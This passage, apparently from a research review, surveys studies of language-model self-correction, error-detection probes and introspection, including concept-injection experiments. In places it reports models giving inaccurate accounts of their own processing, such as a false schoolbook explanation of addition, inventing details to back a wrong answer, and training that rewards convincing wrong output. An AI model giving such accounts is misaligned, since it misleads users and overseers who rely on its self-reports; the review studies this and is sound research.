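| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column shows results from the method behind some of the earlier gains. A program compared each answer with the correct one and let the model revise only the wrong ones, so the model never had to detect an error and could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Even guessing does well under these conditions. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, replacing each wrong answer with a random choice from the untried options would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent in two rounds, close to the 89.7 it actually got.

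Other gains came from unfair comparisons. Three copies of ChatGPT debated school maths problems for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and got 83.0 per cent of the problems right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2 per cent. In a writing task, the original experiment gave some of the instructions only in the request for feedback. When the model had full instructions from the start, revision lowered its score from 81.8 to 75.1.

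Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. But their prompts were partly responsible for the poor results, because asking a model to look for problems implies that there are some. After one revision, Llama-2's maths score fell from 62.0 per cent to between 43.5 and 58.0 per cent, depending on how they worded the request.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen and colleagues (2023) studied finding errors separately from correcting them. Models at the time could correct an error when told where it was, but could not find it themselves. They missed even simple, unambiguous mistakes, according to the literature review in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024).

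### The same error in two places

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and then check a step or try another method. Developers usually train them with rewards for correct final answers, so a solution that contains a mistake and its correction still earns the reward. Ordinary chat models learn mostly from polished answers, which contain few corrections.

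In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether ordinary models lack the ability to correct themselves or just don't use it. He placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In his example, when a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer is 3, the model corrected the user. When the user only asked the question and the experimenter began the model's reply with "The answer is 3", the model ended its reply without correcting the error.

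He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that were not trained to reason, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 per cent.

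Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did better with errors in their own replies. Qwen3-14B is the most informative case because the same weights can run with or without written reasoning. Averaged over three sets of problems, it recovered from 11.7 per cent of the errors in its own reply without reasoning and 84.3 per cent with it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the model recovered from 86.8 per cent without reasoning. It must therefore have been able to correct most of these errors, but it seldom did so without either written reasoning or the added "Wait".

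Training data seems to explain much of this. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in datasets used for further training. The typical example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 170 in one large dataset written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Almost none of the examples were about maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking.

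Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguished an error in the user's message from the same error in the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made two small models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods that improve self-correction don't explain why writing a token makes a model less likely to detect an error in it.

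The size of the blind spot is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui instead took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Every item in the main test also contains an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would score well.

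### What happens to right answers

A fairer test is to have a model reconsider all its answers, including the right ones. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this by prompting models to think again. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The models changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

These figures imply that the models corrected about 23 per cent of their wrong answers and changed about the same share of their right answers to wrong ones. The score improved because the models had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Reconsidering was still better than a fresh attempt, which would produce about as many losses as gains. On crosswords, corrections only slightly outnumbered new errors, by 5,380 to 5,004.

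The models rarely changed course without being told to, and doing so didn't reliably help, even when they were uncertain. "Aha" moments in written reasoning are therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a mistake.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. It found that training models to reason made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but these were not the behaviours most closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best predictors of a right answer, while admitting uncertainty was often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers. These are only correlations, and a model may express more doubt simply because a problem is hard. Still, how often a model checks its work is a poor measure of how well it checks.

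Surrounding text can also make a model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long inputs made models write shorter solutions with less self-verification. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of unfinished solutions to olympiad problems raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between long and normal inputs. Removing the extra input improved the same solutions more. A model that checked only in response to signs of an error would be less sensitive to irrelevant text.

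### Signs of error in the activations

A model might register a mistake internally without mentioning it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in six open reasoning models. They split each written solution at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", identified the intermediate answer in each part and labelled it right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict the label from the model's last-layer activations at the end of that part.

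The probes worked well on the kind of problem they were trained on. For a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, a probe trained on school maths had an AUROC of 0.82 on that subject, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.80 on a harder maths set and 0.69 on competition problems, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Yet a probe trained on the logic puzzles scored 0.81 on the competition problems, so logic and maths seem to share part of the signal. That probe's confidence was badly calibrated, with an average error of 0.31.

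A probe can do well by recognising easy problems, on which most intermediate answers are right. This may explain why a probe could predict with about 65 per cent accuracy whether the next intermediate answer would be right when the model was only a tenth of the way through the reasoning leading to it. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent by the end of that reasoning, which suggests that the activations also contained information about how that particular attempt was going.

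Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in the corresponding Llama model without reasoning training, and suggest that training on long solutions strengthens self-verification. But long solutions also contain more evidence for a probe to use, such as whether the model keeps reaching the same answer. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations predicted its success at maths no better than another model's activations did. Repeating that comparison on partly finished solutions would show whether the signal is specific to the model writing the solution or also appears in other capable models that read it.

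*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports another kind of monitoring. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is ready to output. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply for it with the option it had rejected. Immediately after this opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. The signal was much weaker in the base model, and in tests where the reply began with the model's preferred option, a factual error or another person's obviously wrong preference.

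When its reply began by choosing an option it had rejected, Sonnet 4.5 argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases and ended the reply in 11 per cent. It backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences. When the reply instead began with a factual error or misstated another person's preference, the model argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped.

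Two further experiments also found signs of monitoring that were rare or absent in the base model:

- When Sonnet 4.5 played a fictional character, or had drifted away from its usual manner in a long conversation, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared at the start of its turn.
- When told not to think about something while copying a sentence, it usually failed, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent. Neither appeared when it was told to think about the same thing.

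The researchers interpret the second result only tentatively as metacognition. The instruction not to think about something may itself evoke the idea of failure, whether or not the model has failed. The "BUT" result has better controls but shows a conflict with a preference rather than an error in a chain of reasoning.

### Do models act on these signals?

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop a model as soon as an intermediate answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24 per cent without reducing accuracy. Without the probe, the model kept working even though it had information it could have used to stop. This isn't necessarily poor control, because if training rewarded right answers and didn't penalise length, another check wouldn't have reduced the model's reward.

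In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving problems. The models were right more often when they reported higher confidence, but their confidence had no consistent relationship with how long they reasoned.

The researchers then built a harness to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 act on its confidence. They used 100 separate problems to learn which combinations of the two ratings indicated a reliable answer. If an answer seemed unreliable, the harness made the model try again. The model could see its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier working, which might have led it to repeat the same mistake. A final step chose between the attempts. The table compares this method with others on 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning.

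| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Keep reasoning after "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Always make four attempts, then combine | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

In 2023, asking a model to criticise its answer tended to lower its score, but it raised Sonnet 4.6's by four points without any outside feedback (second row). The last row shows that the model's confidence is useful for deciding when to try again, since the harness scored higher than making four attempts at every question, at little more than half the cost. Most of the benefit was on difficult problems. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 74.6 per cent on the hardest coding questions and fell slightly on the easiest.

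But the model's confidence ratings did not reliably identify the best of several attempts at the same problem, so Cao and colleagues hid them from the final step. The ratings seem to measure mainly how hard a problem is for the model, which is enough to decide whether to retry but not to find a mistake.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey reports further gaps in monitoring and control. Models predict their success on a task better than chance, but reasoning models are no better at this than other models. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't keep track of the length of its own reasoning, although smaller models trained on its output had internal estimates of how far through a solution they were. In several studies, reflection barely changed a model's confidence or reinforced its errors.

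Better reasoning can also make self-assessment worse. In the digit-manipulation study mentioned earlier, *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models and found that long reasoning made confidence less informative. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was best at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Sha and colleagues suggest that long solutions are harder to evaluate because they have many intermediate steps.

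More reasoning can also make a model confident in a wrong answer to a factual question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question on which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, considered a few possibilities and then declined to answer. At higher effort it began with the same doubts, but then invented supporting details and became confident in a wrong answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that reasoning models said "I don't know" less often on tests of factual knowledge. In maths, more reasoning can expose a contradiction, but a model that lacks a fact can only check a guess against its other guesses.

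Some models did use their own confidence in Ackerman's delegation games, but those games gave them an explicit choice, whereas a model in the middle of a solution has to start checking its work without being prompted.

### Missing skills or the wrong rewards?

Some alignment researchers argue that much of the plausible but wrong output, or "slop", that language models produce comes from missing metacognitive skills. These include asking which part of a question is still unresolved, arguing against a favoured conclusion and deciding how much checking a claim deserves. People practise these skills until they become automatic and rarely write them down, so ordinary text is a good source for learning grammar, a weaker one for reasoning and a poor one for managing reasoning.

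*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared people thinking aloud with written reasoning from 18 models on the same problems. People spent more time assessing their own thinking, while models often rechecked claims they had already verified. Models also used a narrower range of strategies on loosely defined problems, where a wider range would have helped. Prompting them to use the missing strategies greatly improved results on some problems but worsened them almost as often.

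The best objection is that when the people or AI systems that grade answers can't spot a subtle mistake, training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one, and may reward an agreeable answer more. Better metacognition might then improve a model's code, which tests can check, but do little for its conversation. Defenders of the argument accept that this incentive will remain, but expect it to matter less as companies use models for work that depends on correct results.

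The evidence on self-correction suggests that both incentives and ability matter. Qwen3-14B could correct most of the planted errors but usually didn't without written reasoning, so training had affected when it used a skill it already had. But in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, models that had to reconsider their correct maths answers got nearly a quarter of them wrong, and better incentives to check would not have helped them recognise which answers to leave alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model to find its own mistakes and then count its errors in code and in advice that users can't easily verify. If only the code improved, rewards would be the more likely cause of the remaining errors.

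## Can a model observe and report its own internal states?

When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation and found a different method. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92, while a parallel path used only the last digits to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together the two results give 95.

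The model's training text contains many descriptions of how people add, so it could give the schoolbook explanation without any information about its own activations.

Even if the network did carry the 1, the explanation would be weak evidence of introspection, because the model would probably have written the same words either way. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

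- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training.
- Internality: the state doesn't influence the report by way of the model's own output. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea can read them and infer that it is preoccupied with the sea.
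- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. If an experimenter stimulates the concept of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may simply have made that word more likely.

Many researchers also ask for privileged access, which means that the report uses information an outsider with the same input would not have.

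### Planting a thought

To check whether a report is grounded, an experimenter needs to know what state the model is in. Lindsey's solution, called concept injection, is to create the state:

1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average for other words left a vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
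3. He added the bread vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Another model graded the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could notice that the word is out of place.

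Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, though its true rate of false claims could be as high as about 3 per cent.

The failures varied with the strength and layer of the injection. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections. In one trial where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting anything, then added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections dominated the reply. For example, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. With injections in later layers, it sometimes noticed the concept only after the word had appeared in its reply.

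Lindsey checked for simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model also did about as well (18 per cent) when he let it discuss any concept after answering "no", so it wasn't claiming detection just to get a chance to talk about the injected one. But it needed to be told what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

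Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected the bread vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not only on how well the word fitted the conversation. The effect was strongest with injections at a different, earlier layer, so it probably relies on a separate mechanism.

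### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In small models, an injection can bias the answer towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B raised the score for "yes" whatever the question was. The effect on the question about injected thoughts correlated at 0.999 with the effect on factual questions.

Larger models do better than this, but mostly at noticing a change rather than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent. The models made no false claims in a small number of control trials, but neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any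 layer.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", although the wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers if the models had partly recognised the concepts. Right answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, at one layer after about 43 words instead of about 12. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but for injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.

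The most likely explanation is that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses the concept, unless the continuing injection makes it more likely to say the right word. If the same is true of Claude, its ability to detect an injected concept in Lindsey's experiment is better evidence of introspection than its ability to name the concept.

Qwen's reports of detecting injected thoughts were partly due to a bias towards answering "yes". In 29 per cent of trials at one layer and strength, the injections made it claim that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent, it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias does not explain the whole effect.

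In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Any remaining trace of the concept had to come from the stored activations at earlier positions. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. The signal for "yes" was strong around layer 60 of 64 but faded before the output.

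The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best of 24 prompts, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, about as much as narrowing nine options to three. This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, but they reply that a trace of the concept can persist without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

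Other results also suggest that the model had little information about the intervention. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as a correct one. The document's effect didn't generalise well. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

### How the answer changes from no to yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the detection of injected disturbances in Google's Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in particular directions. The evidence carriers suppress features in later layers, called gates, which promote the answer "no". If they suppress the gates enough, the model answers "yes".

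When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they gave the gates their disturbed activity without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. In some pairs of opposite vectors, both vectors triggered detection, which wouldn't happen if the injections worked only by pushing activations along a single "yes" direction.

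The ability to detect a thought comes from training after the base model is built. The base version of Gemma reported a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish each training stage, fine-tuning on example replies didn't produce this ability. It first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two replies.

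But later training also seems to discourage models from reporting what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector to make the model report injections correctly, and added it to the activations in every trial. It raised detection of concepts outside its training set by 75 percentage points without false positives. The default detection rate therefore understates what the network can detect. However, the vector was trained on this task, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same signal for anything else.

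Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found that different components played similarly separate roles in three smaller models. They injected a vector at one of ten positions in the text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position.

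Random vectors of the same size didn't produce the same effect, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance. But Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the results overstate how well the models would do with a typical concept.

### The part of a concept that reaches words

The J-space, which holds intermediate results when a model reasons silently, also determines what a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

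They also swapped the J-space part of each concept's vector and the remainder separately, as they had in their tests of silent reasoning. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance here. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
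|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

Part of this result follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The last two rows are more informative, because they show that most of a concept's representation can influence a report only through the J-space. This might explain the false account of addition. If the steps of the calculation never enter the J-space, the model can't describe them and has to rely on what people write about adding. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

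The experiment meets Lindsey's grounding condition, since the model's report changes with its internal state. It doesn't show metacognitive representation, because a model can name the sport it has in mind without representing that it is thinking about that sport. The researchers found similar results with injected thoughts, but they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, so the model skipped the harder step of recognising that something had changed.

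### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. They accept that injection experiments test privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But they object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's experiment, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected.

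The researchers therefore added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model at length that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5 per cent of these trials but in only 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection. The researchers then added a third option, a manipulated prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of two wordings.

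| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model chose the two kinds of interference almost equally often, but its answers did depend somewhat on which kind had occurred. In the trials where it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" 52 per cent of the time after an injection and 38 per cent after a manipulated prompt. With the other wording, its answers were near chance.

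In the bottom row's trials, a model could have identified the manipulation just by reading the prompt. Llama still answered "nothing" in more than half of them, which suggests another problem, that it didn't fully understand the question. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study, so we don't know whether those would do better.

Their second target is self-report classification. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model processed sentences about people's actions, some unethical. The experimenters labelled each sentence by where the model's activations for it fell along a chosen direction, then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to require access to those activations.

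But if the direction separates ethical actions from unethical ones, the model can learn from the examples that one label means "unethical", and then it needs only to understand the sentences. Singh and colleagues showed that even less is needed to predict labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations. A classifier that saw only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as Llama. When the labels came from directions unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

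The same problem appeared in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which models had to predict how strongly their own knowledge competed with a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two words from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models.

These results remove the evidence for privileged access in both experiments, but they don't prove that models lack it. The test with meaningless directions is especially hard to pass, since even a person who can report being hungry couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude only that the evidence is insufficient.

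Locating a disturbance is also easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6. Even in a network with random weights, the probe got 37.2 per cent right, about three times the chance rate. A disturbance therefore leaves a detectable trace in an untrained network. A model only has to learn to read that trace, which doesn't require a general ability to inspect its own processing.

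How well the evidence supports the introspection claim depends partly on how introspection is defined. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report is grounded and internal. Singh and colleagues want evidence of second-order computation, in which the model represents a fact about its own processing. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector got too long, and nobody would call that introspection. Gemma's circuit is more complicated than this rule, but it could still serve the same kind of function.

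There is good evidence that some models can detect disturbances to their activations by an internal route. The evidence that they can recognise what someone has injected is much weaker, and these experiments do not show that they have a general ability to inspect their own states.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another test of privileged access, which doesn't disturb the model, is whether it can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements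 matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on four tasks, without fine-tuning the models for them or allowing written reasoning. In one task, a model predicted one of the first ten words of its own reply. In another, it predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would take if it could reason first. The other two tasks were to identify which version of a question had produced a reply, and to write clues that would help a fresh copy of the model guess a secret word.

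On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the advantage seems small. Self-prediction scored 64.2 per cent across the four tasks, while the averages listed for individual models ranged from 55.8 to 66.9 per cent. The clue task added little evidence because every model scored above 90 per cent on it.

On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when it had to choose immediately. This could reflect knowledge of its own future decisions, but being asked for a prediction may instead have improved its thinking about the dilemma. When Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest led to a broader analysis.

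Models might also succeed on these tasks through self-simulation. A model asked for the third word of its reply can begin to compute the reply internally and read off that word. Forbidding written reasoning prevents it from doing this in text but not within a forward pass. Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access but not as second-order computation. The access is privileged because an outsider doesn't have the simulated reply. Binder and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own result.

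These studies therefore support the view that a model has modest privileged access to its own behaviour. This fits the small advantage that probes on a model's own activations had in predicting which facts it knew. This evidence doesn't show that a model can explain why it behaves as it does.

### From disturbances to ordinary decisions

The best evidence about ordinary decisions comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would choose. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as price and noise. The training data contained only choices, never the weights. They then asked the model to state the weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't work them out from its earlier answers or guess random weights from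 common sense.

Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no example had taught the model to report.

Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models to find out what inside the network makes reports accurate. The models in each pair chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate reporters. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Accurate reports seem to require the preferences to be stored where the reporting process can use them. Training only some of the early layers of a smaller model also made its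 reports more accurate, as this explanation predicts.

This is better evidence of grounded self-report than a report of an injected thought, because the reported state also drives the model's decisions and nobody has disturbed it. But the preferences are stable traits that the model learned from thousands of examples, so reporting them is different from reporting a step in a calculation that happens once. Reports also don't always become accurate when behaviour does. The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

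A state can strongly affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed what a model did. Before the model was trained to name the state, the researchers' questions produced no more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A probe could still read the state where the answer formed, and the model could learn to name it without error.

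A model's ability to detect an artificial disturbance is weak evidence that it can monitor its ordinary reasoning. An injection can be several times as large as a normal activation and is unrelated to the text, but a calculation mistake need not be unusual in either way. If a model writes 50 where it should have written 52, its activations may look much like those for a correct step, so a circuit that detects strange states would have nothing to respond to. To notice the error, the model has to compare its result with what the step should have produced. Researchers could test whether the two abilities are connected by adding Macar and colleagues' trained vector while a model solves problems and measuring whether it finds more of its own mistakes.
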